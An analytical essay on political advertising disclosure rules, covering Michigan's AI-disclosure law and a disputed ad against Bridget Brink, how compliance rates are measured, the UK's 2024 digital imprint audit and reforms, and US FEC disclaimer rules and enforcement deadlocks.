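# What political advertising disclosure rules teach about enforcing AI content disclosure

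## What disclosure rules require and how compliance is measured

Political disclosure rules are laws and platform policies that require people who publish campaign material to attach information about it. The older kind requires source disclosure, a statement of who published or paid for the material. British law calls this statement an imprint, and it gives the promoter's name and address. American law calls any required notice on an ad a disclaimer, and the familiar one begins "paid for by". Since 2018 the large platforms have also kept public, searchable archives of the ads they have run, called ad libraries.

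Newer rules require AI disclosure, a statement that someone used AI to generate or alter the content. Michigan's version took effect in February 2024. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), more than 30 American states had passed some law on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026. The most common requirement is a notice on the ad. These laws have almost no enforcement history, but the rules on disclosing who paid for an ad have decades of it, which may offer clues about how the new laws will fare.

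### One ad, two notices

In June 2026 Michigan Values PAC ran a television ad against Bridget Brink, a former US ambassador to Ukraine who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Michigan Values PAC is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money if it does not coordinate with a candidate. The ad combined footage of Brink's 2019 Senate confirmation hearing with a shot of Donald Trump and a folder with her picture on it. According to Michigan Advance's *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* (2026), the ad carried a notice that Michigan Values PAC had paid for it and that no candidate had authorized it.

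A Lansing resident, whom Brink's campaign identified as a supporter, complained to the state that the ad was missing a second notice. The complaint alleged that the folder scene never happened, that someone had made it with AI, and that Michigan law required the ad to disclose this. Hermani (2026) reported in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* that the PAC denied using AI. Michigan Advance ran the ad through two detection tools. One rated it likely human-made, and the other found no strong signs of AI.

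Viewers could learn from the source disclosure the name of an organization and that no candidate had approved the message. An AI disclosure would have addressed whether the folder scene was an actual recording. Neither disclosure bears on whether the criticism of Brink was fair.

An AI notice can also overstate how much of an ad is AI-generated. The *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* requires a notice on any paid ad containing an image, audio or video that is wholly or substantially AI-generated, but the required wording describes the whole ad as generated "in whole or substantially" by AI. If the complaint was right, the PAC had to put that sentence on an ad that also used genuine hearing footage. A sponsor with little to hide might still resist such a notice.

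### Who has to disclose, and in what form

Legislators can put the duty on the speaker, on the company that carries the message, or on the company that makes the AI tool.

Michigan's AI section places the duty to disclose on the speaker, meaning whoever "creates, originally publishes, or originally distributes" a paid political ad. It exempts stations that are paid to air such ads, as well as online and print publishers that have a written policy requiring the notice. Speakers usually know how an ad was made, but they are numerous and short-lived, and they have a motive not to disclose. Michigan Values PAC, for example, had registered with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) only a month before the complaint.

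Carriers are fewer and easier to find than sponsors, and they have the invoices. American broadcasters and cable systems have long had to keep public records of the political ads they sell, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) hosts online. In the FCC's *Political Files*, the 2022 folder for one Michigan cable system lists its sponsors, including Put Michigan First and MI Families United. Extending such duties to online platforms is legally harder in the United States. According to WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*, a California law of this type, AB 2655, was struck down in August 2025 because a federal statute shields platforms from civil liability for what their users post.

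The toolmaker is the only outside party involved when the content is created. California's AI Transparency Act, which Digiday's *AI Briefing* covered while it was still a bill, places duties on toolmakers.

A disclosure duty can take three forms. The first is a notice shown to the viewer, which legislators can specify closely. Michigan requires a video notice to stay on screen for at least four seconds, in letters at least as large as most of the other text, and to be spoken aloud for at least three seconds. The second is an archive, which lets people look up ads later. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, used Meta's ad library to establish that a nonprofit's AI ads about James Talarico, a Texas candidate for the US Senate, had appeared on Facebook screens roughly 1.4 million times. The third is a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark or signed metadata,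 which software can detect and people may not see. Colorado requires both a machine-readable mark and a visible label.

### What has to go right

For a disclosure to inform a voter, the rule has to cover the ad, and the speaker has to know that and add the disclosure. The disclosure has to stay attached as the ad spreads, and the voter has to notice it. Someone also has to be able to detect and punish missing disclosures, or speakers who would rather not comply have little reason to.

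Small losses at each step add up. If coverage, knowledge, labelling, survival and attention each succeed nine times in ten, independently of one another, only about 59 percent of the ads that should inform a viewer will do so (0.9 to the fifth power), even if no one tries to cheat.

**Coverage** was a problem for the Brink complaint, because it was unclear at the time whether the ad needed a notice. Michigan's AI section extends to ads about candidates for federal office. But a spokesperson for the state's Department of State told Bridge Michigan that the wider act's definition of "candidate" excludes federal candidates, and that the department was still reviewing whether the AI rule applied to outside groups spending on federal races.

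Source disclosure rules have similar borderline cases. The Electoral Commission's *Draft statutory guidance on digital imprints* (2023), written for British campaigners, gives the example of a group that buys three ads because it wants to restore the death penalty. An ad attacking a party that opposes the death penalty needs an imprint, as does an ad calling for a referendum on the issue. An ad that only predicts good effects from executions does not need one, because its primary purpose is to win support for a policy, and the rule covers only support for parties, candidates, office-holders or referendums.

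The Commission classes a post as organic material if no one paid the platform to carry it, even if a campaign paid an influencer to post it on the influencer's own channel. Organic material needs an imprint only if it comes from or on behalf of a party, candidate, elected office-holder or registered campaigner and concerns an election, a referendum or a petition to recall an MP.

Many American AI rules apply only in a window of 60 to 120 days before an election, according to WashU Law. Others depend on how believable the content is. Oregon's covers depictions that a reasonable person would take to be of a real individual. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes a case that may depend on this test, in which a candidate's unlabelled video showed the state's governor with glowing red eyes in a scene set at a Satanic ritual.

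Knowledge of the disclosure rules is uneven. Michigan Values PAC paid a Washington consultancy $5,366.67 for compliance services in July 2026. The woman who reported the Oregon videos, a candidate for Congress, told VanderHart that she learned about the state's AI rule only during that race, two years after the legislature passed it. An unpaid supporter with a video generator is even less likely to have heard of it.

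Adding the notice can be easy for a willing speaker. Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor of Michigan, ended a fully synthetic video with an AI-generated version of the state's attorney general reading the required notice.

Where a notice is placed affects whether it stays with an ad that people repost or clip. In the Electoral Commission's sample ads, some imprints appear in the text above a picture and others inside the picture itself. Only the imprints inside the picture remain when someone saves and reposts it. Michigan lets the spoken notice come at the beginning or the end of a video, so a clip from the middle won't include it.

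Viewers can also miss a notice that stays on screen the whole time. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an 85-second ad in which a lifelike, fabricated James Talarico read out the real Talarico's old posts and praised them in comments that appear to be invented. The words "AI GENERATED" were visible in a bottom corner for almost the entire ad, mostly small and faint. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, said he missed the label the first time he watched (Dale, *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*). Even viewers who noticed it would not have learned which words were Talarico's own.

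Detection and punishment have so far depended on complaints from people with a stake in the race. A Brink supporter filed the complaint about the Brink ad, and in Oregon a Democrat reported a Republican. Michigan officials told Bridge Michigan that the state received one complaint about undisclosed AI use in an ad between the start of its law in 2024 and July 2026. The maximum fine there for a first violation is $250, less than 0.1% of the roughly $365,000 that Michigan Values PAC had put into cable time for the Brink ad.

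### Counting compliance in 1,000 ads

The compliance rate is the share of material covered by a rule that complies with it. The hard part is determining how much material the rule covers.

Suppose 1,000 different political ads run in a state before an election, and 200 of them contain AI content that the law requires them to disclose. If 80 of those 200 carry the notice, the compliance rate is 40 percent. Dividing by all 1,000 ads would give 8 percent, which does not measure compliance because the other 800 ads had nothing to disclose.

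Outsiders do not know which 200 ads the law covers and have to find them. Say that a team of monitors flags 150 ads as AI-made: the 80 with notices, 40 of the unlabelled ones, and 30 that turn out to contain only ordinary editing. Two measures describe how well the monitors did:

- Precision is the share of flagged ads that the rule truly covers. Here it is 120 out of 150, or 80 percent.
- Recall is the share of covered ads that the monitors flagged. Here it is 120 out of 200, or 60 percent.

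The recall figure overstates how well the monitors catch violations, because ads that carry a notice are easy to find. The monitors caught a third of the ads that broke the rule (40 of 120), and that rate is what matters to anyone thinking of breaking it.

Now suppose the monitors check their list, discard the 30 mistakes and publish a compliance rate. They know of 120 AI ads, and 80 of those carry notices, so they report 67 percent. The true figure is still 40. The 80 violations they missed have dropped out of the denominator, and the result gets rosier as the searching gets worse:

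| Unlabelled AI ads found (out of 120) | Known AI ads | Apparent compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 200 | 40% |
| 60 | 140 | 57% |
| 40 | 120 | 67% |
| 12 | 92 | 87% |
| 0 | 80 | 100% |

If *c* is the true compliance rate and *r* is the share of unlabelled ads that monitors find, the apparent rate is *c* / (*c* + *r*(1 − *c*)). Missed ads raise the apparent rate, while mistaken flags lower it. Monitors who left their 30 mistaken flags in the count would report compliance of 80 out of 150, or 53 percent.

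Counts of real AI ads cannot yield a compliance rate, because an ad is counted only if someone recognizes it as AI-generated or its maker acknowledges using AI. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many of the ads on their list carried no disclosure. Less than three weeks later, Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, put the number of identified AI ads above 200. Such counts prove that undisclosed AI ads exist and give a minimum for their number.

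Platform enforcement is also hard to measure. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) describes researchers who submitted harmless ads to Facebook and Google to see how many the companies wrongly blocked, a method that provides no information about the violations they let through. Independent sampling is better because it can find those violations. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) reports on a small, independently collected sample from Brazil's 2018 elections that included political ads missing from Facebook's library, which relied on advertisers to declare that their ads were political.

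### Records outside the maker's hands

Independent sampling suits source disclosure because viewers can usually tell that an ad attacking a candidate should name its sponsor. But whether the ad needs an AI notice depends on how it was made, which viewers may not be able to tell from watching it.

The funding of the Brink ad is well documented. Michigan Values PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), a filing with the FEC, lists a treasurer, a Washington post office box, $750,000 in receipts and a debt of $365,500 to a company named Orlattle for a media buy. That debt plus the $479,257 the committee had already reported spending on the race comes to about $845,000, the figure Bridge Michigan published in July. The same article identified the PAC's only funder as The Bench, a Washington group that was backing one of Brink's rivals. If the PAC had put a false name on its ad, these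 records would have contradicted it.

The funder's name came out weeks after the ad first aired, though before the August 4 primary. Nonprofits don't have to name their donors, and groups whose ads avoid words like "elect" or "support" can avoid filing FEC reports altogether, as NOTUS's *Michigan Democrats Allege ‘Dark Money’ Group Violated TV Ad Rules* explains. Even then, a reporter may find a lead. In another Michigan race, the Miami Herald took the name of a sponsor's board officer from paperwork at television stations and matched it to the treasurer of an earlier group with known backers. The match falls well short of proof, but the name came from a document the sponsor did not control.

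There was no such document to show whether the ad used AI. The complainant pointed to how the folder scene looked, reporters used two detection tools, and the PAC denied the claim. Any project files or software logs that existed were with the people who made the ad or the company whose tool they might have used.

Toolmakers can sometimes identify content made with their own AI. When the governor of Texas posted a picture of what appeared to be a female Talarico, Google's Gemini flagged most or all of it as generated or edited by Google's AI, according to Tuquero. This kind of check covers only one company's products and works only while the company's mark remains in the content. A campaign that runs an open model on its own computer can leave the mark out.

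If enforcement depends on access to records, source disclosure rules would likely fail mostly at the limits of what they cover, among unpaid posts, issue ads and groups with hidden donors. AI disclosure rules would likely fail there too, and also on ads the law clearly covers, whenever the maker is willing to deny using AI.

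## The United Kingdom's digital imprints at the 2024 general election

The United Kingdom has required imprints on online campaign material since November 2023, and the general election of July 2024 was the first under the rule. The election is a favourable test for source disclosure because the name on a social media account usually shows whether a post needs an imprint.

*Making elections more transparent?* (Dommett, Luke and Gordon, 2025) examined about a thousand items from parties, candidates and campaign groups on four platforms close to polling day. Almost a third of the items that needed an imprint had none, and few of the others fully met the official guidance. Neither the police nor the Electoral Commission, the independent body that oversees elections and regulates political finance, formally investigated any digital imprint case from that election.

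### The Scottish precursor

British law already required printed election material to identify its printer and promoter. Scotland was the first part of the UK to extend the duty to the internet. For its 2014 independence referendum, campaign material had to give the name and address of the promoter, and of anyone on whose behalf the promoter published it, unless this was "not reasonably practicable". The Electoral Commission noted afterwards that campaigners and the public were confused about what needed an imprint. Dommett and colleagues found no systematic study of whether campaigners had complied.

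Scotland adopted digital imprints for its own parliamentary and council elections in 2020, according to the Electoral Commission's *New law shows voters who is behind political ads*. When the Commission surveyed candidates after the 2022 council elections, 88 percent said they understood the requirement and 72 percent said it was easy to meet. Neither figure measures how many posts had imprints.

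Scottish voters' longer experience of the rule does not seem to have made them surer of who is behind online campaigning. IFF Research's *Electoral Integrity Programme Evaluation* (2025), a study for the government, cites a 2024 survey in which 24 percent of adults in Scotland felt very or fairly certain that they could identify the promoter of digital campaign material, compared with 31 percent in Great Britain as a whole. No earlier survey had asked the question, so the gap could have other causes.

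### Who needs an imprint, and where it can go

The Elections Act 2022 extended the digital imprint requirement to the whole country from 1 November 2023. Parliament's Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, in *The Work of the Electoral Commission* (2022), had welcomed the change but asked for regular reviews of whether the rule covered enough material and was enforced effectively.

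Under the Act, whether a paid ad needs an imprint depends on its purpose, regardless of who paid for it. Unpaid campaign material needs an imprint only if it comes from a party, a candidate or another body listed in the law.

Private individuals are not on that list, so they can campaign in their own posts without publishing a name and address. The government said it wanted to protect people "simply expressing their political opinions online". The exemption ends if they pay, so a post that someone boosts on Facebook becomes a paid ad and the wider test applies. A Commission official told IFF Research that this was fairly difficult to explain to campaigners.

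The imprint must be part of the material unless that is not reasonably practicable, which depends on what the platform technically allows. Campaigners cannot justify leaving it out of the material by saying it would spoil the design, weaken the message or take too long to add. If including it is not reasonably practicable, the imprint can go somewhere directly accessible from the material, usually one click away.

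The Commission left much of this to judgement. An imprint must be legible on any device and stay on screen long enough to read, but the guidance, unlike Michigan's AI law, sets no minimum type size or display time. The Commission was also unsure about some platforms. A presentation by one of its staff, Nicholson, in *Putting the policy into practice*, listed Facebook ads and videos as examples where embedding an imprint would often be practicable, and tweets, followed by a question mark, as an example where it often would not be.

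### The audit

Dommett and colleagues chose 298 public accounts belonging to 22 national parties, 84 local parties, 134 candidates and 58 non-party campaign groups that had registered with the Commission. For each account, they looked for one Facebook ad and one post each from Facebook, X, TikTok and Instagram. They took the account's first item from 3 July 2024, the day before the vote, or its most recent one from that year if it had published nothing that day.

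The study covered 1,140 of a possible 1,490 items because not every account used every format. Three coders recorded whether each item needed an imprint, whether it had one, how many clicks it took to see the imprint, whether it was legible and how long it stayed visible. Two coders independently assessed a tenth of the material. Their agreement was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually treat 0.8 as reliable.

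The coders judged that 991 of the 1,140 items needed an imprint. Of these, 683 (68.9%) had one in some form and 308 (31.1%) had none. The paper's text gives the share without an imprint as 34.1%, but the counts and the paper's table support 31.1%.

As the researchers read the guidance, full compliance required an imprint that was inside the material, visible without a click, on screen for more than five seconds and legible. Only 56 items (5.7%) met this standard. Another 287 (29.0%) had a legible, lasting imprint one click away, which would satisfy the rule if embedding it was impracticable. If that was true in all 287 cases, 343 items (34.6%) complied. The other 648 (65.4%) did not comply either way.

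Many of the excuses look weak. The researchers did not assess practicability item by item, but they found fully compliant imprints on all four platforms. They also found that many campaigners had put the imprint in a profile biography or header image when the post itself had room for it. The fallback is easiest to justify on X, where posts have a character limit. Campaigners there put 120 of 169 imprints outside the post.

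The counts show a conflict between putting an imprint in the material and making it readable. Campaigners embedded 293 imprints where a viewer could see them without clicking, and only 56 (about 19%) passed the tests for legibility and time on screen. Of the 347 imprints one click away, 287 (83%) passed. The true pass rates are slightly higher, because both totals include some imprints on items that did not need one.

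Imprints on profile pages were more often readable, probably because the platform displays profile text in its own type and keeps it on the page, while a campaign's designer decides how small the words in an image will be. As a result, the imprints that voters could read were mostly the ones that would be lost when someone reposted the material.

### Platforms and campaigners

Facebook ads were the most likely to have an imprint, and TikTok and Instagram posts the least.

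| Format | Needed an imprint | Had one in some form | Met the guidance in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook ads | 172 | 147 (85.5%) | 15 (8.7%) |
| Facebook posts | 245 | 170 (69.4%) | 7 (2.9%) |
| X posts | 217 | 158 (72.8%) | 11 (5.1%) |
| TikTok posts | 147 | 88 (59.9%) | 10 (6.8%) |
| Instagram posts | 210 | 120 (57.1%) | 13 (6.2%) |
| All | 991 | 683 (68.9%) | 56 (5.7%) |

Facebook's lead in ads may be partly because the company already asked political advertisers to declare themselves. But coders judged 54.7 percent of the imprints in its ads illegible, against 30 to 37 percent in the other formats. Many also appeared only inside videos that did not play automatically. Only 62.9 percent of the imprints embedded in Facebook ads were visible without a click, compared with more than 98 percent on TikTok and Instagram. On TikTok, however, 39.6 percent of imprints were on screen for less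 than five seconds.

Across all formats, the coders judged 272 of 722 imprints (37.7%) illegible. The 722 include 39 imprints on items that did not need one. Coders could give several reasons for each illegible imprint, and they gave 395 in all. Tiny text accounted for 222 of these, equivalent to about four in five of the illegible imprints. Colour that faded into the background accounted for 82 and blurring for 44. The remaining 47 included imprints partly hidden behind another image, imprints shown briefly at the end of a video, and two that ran vertically.

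Technical limits explain some of this, but font size and colour are the campaigner's choice. The results also differed by type of campaigner.

| Campaigner | Needed an imprint | Had one in some form | Met the guidance in full | Passed only on the one-click fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National parties | 90 | 84 (93.3%) | 5 (5.6%) | 34 (37.8%) |
| Local parties | 264 | 165 (62.5%) | 13 (4.9%) | 66 (25.0%) |
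| Candidates | 551 | 379 (68.8%) | 24 (4.4%) | 165 (29.9%) |
| Non-party groups | 86 | 55 (64.0%) | 14 (16.3%) | 22 (25.6%) |

National parties nearly always included an imprint, which suggests that knowing the rule and having staff to apply it helped. But the coders found only half of those imprints legible (43 of 86), the lowest share of any group. Non-party groups left out imprints more often, but about three-quarters of the ones they included were legible (61 of 80).

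Northern Irish parties accounted for 47 of the 99 local-party items with no imprint, and local branches of Plaid Cymru, Reform UK, the Scottish National Party and Alba accounted for another 44. Dommett and colleagues note that smaller, less well-resourced parties tended to do worse than Labour and the Conservatives, but did not test whether money was the cause.

### What the 5.7 percent measures

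The audit is much better evidence than a list of complaints, because the researchers started from accounts and looked for failures themselves. Its rates are still not estimates for all 2024 campaign material, because the researchers did not choose accounts at random and took one item per format from each account, however much it had published. A national party's ad seen by millions counts the same as a post from an independent candidate. Candidates supplied 551 of the 991 items, so the overall rates mostly describe them.

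The sample also leaves out campaign groups that had not registered with the Commission. These groups needed imprints on paid political ads but not on organic posts. Dommett and colleagues expect compliance to be lower among obscure and short-lived campaigners, who have less reputation to protect. That seems right, so the audit probably makes the rules look more effective than they are for anonymous advertisers, the people for whom source disclosure matters most.

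Several of the audit's measures were stricter than the law. The researchers based the five-second cutoff and the expectation of no clicks on their own reading of the guidance. The paper's legibility measure recorded whether coders found an imprint easy to spot, but a plain line of small type can be legible and still hard to spot. Failing to comply with the imprint rules is an offence under section 48 of the Elections Act, but an item that failed the audit did not necessarily involve one. A court would have to decide whether the imprint was legible and whether embedding it was practicable.

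Other choices made the results look better than they were. The coders viewed everything on desktop computers, although the guidance requires an imprint to be legible on any device and small text on a monitor is even smaller on a phone. The published results also do not cover whether the name and address in an imprint were complete or correct. One Commission official told IFF Research that a party's own website would break the rule if its imprint had no postal address, even if the site was covered in the party's branding.

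The 308 items with no imprint are the strongest evidence of breaches because identifying them did not require judging type size. Coders still had to judge whether each item needed an imprint, but this was fairly easy when the item came from a candidate's account the day before an election.

Even compliant imprints may not have informed many people. When IFF Research showed voters examples, they said the text was small and seemed deliberately discreet, and that they had not noticed imprints before. One voter pointed out that anyone with editing software could change the name. In experiments, too, some viewers missed the disclosure altogether.

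### Advice in place of penalties

The Commission enforces the rule for material about parties and groups of candidates. The police enforce it for material about particular individuals, such as a single candidate, and for recall petitions and most referendums. Each of the 43 police forces in England and Wales has an officer who handles election matters, and these officers met weekly during the 2024 election to keep their approach consistent. Even so, according to a Commission official, some officers asked in a survey after the election whether the rule applied to social media, which is its main subject.

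The police did no monitoring. The Commission had a small monitoring team, but most cases began with a report through a form on its website. Officials told IFF Research that the number of reports was consistently in double figures each day. Even ten a day would come to more than 400 over a six-week campaign. Many reports were mistaken, and candidates reported one another over material that complied with the rules. The Commission did not have the staff to reply, so some people kept making the same mistaken reports.

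When a report was correct, the Commission or the police told the campaigner what was wrong and asked for a correction. Neither opened an investigation or issued a sanction. An official said that in "all but two cases" campaigners complied straight away.

On this evidence, IFF Research concluded that the authorities had enforced the rule consistently and had found, investigated and sanctioned breaches "as appropriate". It reasoned that stronger powers had been unnecessary because advice had worked and interviewees had described no wilful breaches. It rated campaigners' compliance as only partly achieved, because many had complied only after someone contacted them.

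The evidence for the favourable verdict is limited. IFF Research heard from the officials who enforced the rules, which it acknowledged as a risk of bias, and did not interview campaigners. The officials also said that staff shortages had made follow-up a lower priority, so they cannot have known how many of the people they advised went on to comply. The total behind "all but two" is unknown. Enforcement relied on rivals' complaints and friendly letters, which are least likely to catch deliberate evaders, so the absence of wilful cases is weak evidence that there were none.

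The audit gives a better idea of what advice achieved overall. Most officials said non-compliance was worst early in the campaign. The researchers took their items from the last day wherever they could, yet almost a third still had no imprint.

In February 2025 Jackie Killeen, the Electoral Commission's director of regulation, said that in all cases it had managed to "secure compliance without the need for formal enforcement". Her statement does not seem to be specifically about digital imprints. It comes from *First round of general election spending published* (2025), a press release about the spending returns of smaller parties and campaigners. Killeen named imprints among the new requirements at the election, but the "high levels of compliance" in the release were with political finance laws, and the sentence about enforcement followed a description of the help that the Commission gave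 campaigners with their responsibilities in general.

The statement probably includes imprints, but it does not show how many campaigners used them. The IFF Research interviews confirm the absence of formal enforcement over imprints. They contradict the phrase "in all cases", since at least two campaigners did not comply immediately and many others received no follow-up.

The Commission has since gone beyond advice and fined Reform UK £1,750 over missing imprints (Herbert, 2026, *Reform UK handed fine after breaking electoral law*). The party's accounts on X, Instagram and LinkedIn had lacked imprints between at least November 2025 and January 2026. The fine also covered a February 2026 newspaper ad in the Telegraph, which the Commission found was meant to help Reform candidates in the May 2026 elections. Reform missed the payment deadline, so the fine rose by a quarter to £2,187.50, which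 the party then paid. The fine became public in October 2026, five months after the elections.

A missing imprint on printed material can lead to police and court involvement. During the Gorton and Denton by-election of February 2026, Reform sent voters a letter with no imprint. It looked handwritten and came from a "concerned pensioner" who was giving up on Labour. The printing company took the blame, according to The Lead's *Election campaigning laws*, and the police investigated. Barber (2026), in *Reform ordered to pay Electoral Commission fine over imprint rule breaches*, reported that a High Court judge accepted that the candidate and his agent should not face sanctions.

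Reform had sent a similar letter in Caerphilly a few months earlier, from a supposed lifelong Labour voter. Small print at the end identified it as the party's election material, but local people still called it deceptive. A campaign can follow an imprint rule and still mislead people about who is talking to them.

### The Representation of the People Bill

The government proposes to change who needs an imprint, who enforces the rule and how large the penalties can be. Non-party campaigners must register with the Commission only if they intend to spend more than £10,000, and below that a group's organic posts need no imprint. The UK government's *Imprints* (2026), a policy paper on the Bill, calls this a loophole and proposes requiring imprints from unregistered groups, while individuals would remain exempt. Scotland made the same change for its own elections in a 2025 Act, according to the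 Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* (2026).

The new line between a group and an individual could be hard to enforce. One person who runs a campaign page under an official-sounding name would seem to stay exempt, and a reader cannot tell that page from one run by five people. The platform might be able to, but Spotlight on Corruption's *Credible Deterrence* (2026) points out that the Bill does not give the Commission a power reformers have long recommended, to compel evidence from social media companies outside a formal investigation. The Commission would therefore have to open an investigation before it could demand the records that might show whether one was justified.

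The Bill would also make the Commission the main enforcer of all imprint rules, with the option of referring cases to the police. The government argues that the present split causes confusion, which fits what police officers said about 2024. The change would give the Commission more work in an area where it already lacked the staff to follow up.

According to Full Fact's *Briefing on the Elections Bill*, which describes the government's plans before it introduced the Bill, candidates and others who campaign for a party would have to name the party in their imprints. A candidate's imprint can currently give only the candidate's or agent's name, which may mean nothing to voters. The Electoral Reform Society cites experimental evidence that partisan material can gain an advantage when its label looks non-partisan, so the party's name may be more useful to a reader than the postal address.

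The Commission's maximum fine would rise from £20,000 to £500,000. Spotlight on Corruption calculates that the new maximum would have equalled 1.7 percent of Labour's campaign spending at the last general election and 2.1 percent of the Conservatives'. The current maximum equals less than 0.1 percent for either party. But the current maximum has not been what limits imprint fines. Reform's original fine was under 9 percent of what the Commission could already have imposed, and nobody paid a fine for missing imprints over the 2024 general election. A higher maximum will deter missing imprints only if the Commission opens more cases and seeks larger fines.

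The Bill is not yet law. The House of Commons debated it on 2 September 2026 (Hansard, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026) and passed it soon afterwards. It then went to a committee of the whole House of Lords. Kambo (2026) reported in *Loose ends* on 26 November that peers were still examining it and that the Commission wanted them to strengthen it.

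## "Paid for by" disclaimers in US federal elections

The British regulator lacked the staff to follow up reports of missing imprints. The United States has a dedicated agency for federal campaign finance, the FEC, and its disclaimer rules specify how tall the letters must be and how long they must stay on screen. But the FEC cannot open an investigation without the votes of four commissioners, and it had fewer than four from May 2025 until at least early December 2026.

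### What the notice must contain

Political committees, which include candidates' campaigns, party committees and super PACs, must put a disclaimer on every public communication, according to the FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers*. Public communications include broadcast and newspaper ads, billboards, mass mailings, phone banks and paid internet ads, but not unpaid posts.

Other groups and individuals need a disclaimer only if their ad urges people to elect or defeat a federal candidate, asks for contributions, or is an "electioneering communication", meaning a broadcast, cable or satellite ad that names a federal candidate shortly before an election. This definition does not cover the internet, so a nonprofit that is not a political committee can attack a candidate in an online ad just before the vote without a federal disclaimer, as long as it does not call for the candidate's defeat.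 In its statement *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, the political reform group Issue One calls on Congress to hold digital ads to the same rules as television ads.

The required wording depends on whether a candidate paid for or authorized the ad. A campaign that pays for its own ad only has to name itself. An outside group that pays for an ad no candidate authorized must give its full name and either a street address, a phone number or a website address, and must state that no candidate or candidate's committee authorized the ad.

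In 2002 Congress added a requirement, known as "stand by your ad", for spoken statements in radio and television ads. Candidates must identify themselves and say that they approved the message. On television they must either appear full-screen while speaking or speak over a picture of themselves that fills at least 80 percent of the screen's height. In an outside group's ad, a representative says that the group "is responsible for the content of this advertising". Television ads must also end with a written notice, shown for at least four seconds in letters at least 4 percent of the picture's height (FEC, *Basic rules for disclaimers on radio and TV ads*, 2014).

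Online ads need a written notice that viewers can see without clicking, but no spoken approval. A notice inside a video must stay visible for at least four seconds. The lettering is large enough if it is as large as most of the ad's other text. Michigan's AI law uses the same four-second minimum and type-size comparison.

### How online ads escaped the rule

The federal rules exempt pens, pins and bumper stickers because a disclaimer cannot conveniently fit on them. They also exempt skywriting, water towers and clothing because displaying a disclaimer there is impracticable. These exceptions predate online advertising, but advertisers argued that they also covered very short digital ads.

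The FEC accepted part of that argument. According to the law firm Wiley's *FEC Imposes New Disclaimer Requirements for Small Digital Ads*, the commission relaxed the rule for small banner ads and character-limited text messages that had no room for a full disclaimer. Commissioners then disagreed over which ads were small enough to qualify.

In 2010 Google asked the FEC about its search ads, which were limited to 95 characters. The FEC's current model notice for a fictional outside group, the Court Jesters Union PAC, is 122 characters long, more than an entire ad could hold. Google proposed that each ad show the sponsor's web address and link to a page with the full disclaimer. Four commissioners agreed that this was lawful but not on why, so other companies had no general principle to follow.

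In 2011, Facebook asked the FEC to declare its ads, which were then limited to 160 characters, exempt from disclaimers altogether. No draft answer won the four votes needed, so Facebook got no ruling. Sponsors who left out the disclaimer ran little risk, because the commissioners who would have to vote to pursue them could not agree on whether the rule applied.

The rule's wording was also outdated. It covered ads placed for a fee on "another person's Web site". According to Covington's *What You Need to Know About the FEC's New Internet Communications Disclaimer* (2023), this left out a substantial amount of online advertising that did not run on websites.

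The FEC began work on a new rule in October 2011. It reopened public comment in 2016 and 2017, published two alternative proposals in 2018 and adopted a final version on 1 December 2022. Three presidential elections took place in the meantime. The rule took effect in 2023 and covers paid ads on websites, devices, apps and advertising platforms.

The rule allows a shortened notice, which the FEC calls an adapted disclaimer, if the ad format's limits mean the full disclaimer would not fit or would take up more than 25 percent of the ad. The shortened notice must still state that the ad is paid for and name the payer. It must also show viewers how to reach the full disclaimer in no more than one action, such as a click.

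The Court Jesters' 122-character disclaimer would be exactly a quarter of a 488-character ad. On a platform with a lower limit, the group could write "Paid for by Court Jesters Union PAC", which is 35 characters, and link to the statement that no candidate authorized the ad. In the British audit, campaigners often put an imprint one click away even when the post had room for it. The American test gives campaigners less scope to do this because it sets a percentage and requires the payer's name to stay in the ad.

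The 2022 rule did not cover posts that someone pays to promote after publication. According to Nossaman's *New Internet Communications Rules Issued in Time for 2024 Election*, the FEC removed this provision from the proposal before the vote and asked for more comments. The FEC has since added promoted posts to the definition.

### Four votes at every stage

Most FEC enforcement cases begin with a complaint from the public. *Campaign Finance* (2020), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that such complaints led to 71 percent of the FEC's enforcement actions in fiscal years 2002 to 2017.

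Anyone can file a sworn complaint with the FEC. The accused then has 15 days to respond, with extensions of up to 30 days. The FEC's lawyers recommend what to do, and the commissioners vote on whether there is reason to believe that someone broke the law, and later on whether there is probable cause. If they find probable cause, the FEC must try to negotiate a settlement, which usually includes a penalty. If the two sides can't reach a settlement, the FEC can sue.

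Each of these steps needs four votes. The FEC has six seats, and no party may hold more than three, so neither party can punish its opponents without a vote from outside the party. The four-vote requirement also lets three commissioners block a case.

Between January 2012 and April 2019, the FEC closed 531 cases that the commissioners had discussed in private session. In 269 of them (51 percent), at least one vote deadlocked, with fewer than four commissioners on either side. In 84 (16 percent), every vote on the substance deadlocked. The share of cases in this last group rose from 2 of 61 in 2012 to 24 of 86 in 2018.

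Two commissioners told GAO that these figures were misleading because only the most complex and controversial cases reach a private session. Vacancies also account for some of the rise. From February 2018 the FEC had only four members, so one dissent or abstention could stop a case. Even so, a sponsor deciding whether to break a disputed rule would care most about disputed cases.

A report by Ravel (2017), a Democratic commissioner, describes one such case, in which a complaint accused a nonprofit called the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity of failing to report its spending and leaving required disclaimers off its ads. The ads ran in the 2010 elections, but the commissioners did not reach their final 3–3 split until 2015. Those who opposed going further pointed out that the group had dissolved and had no money, and that the legal time limit had passed or was about to. Slow enforcement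 can sometimes allow a short-lived group to avoid a penalty.

Cases usually take too long to affect the election in question. GAO found that the average time to close a case ranged from 304 to 787 days, depending on the year. The FEC has to keep cases confidential until they close, so voters are unlikely to learn from the agency before they vote that an ad broke the rules.

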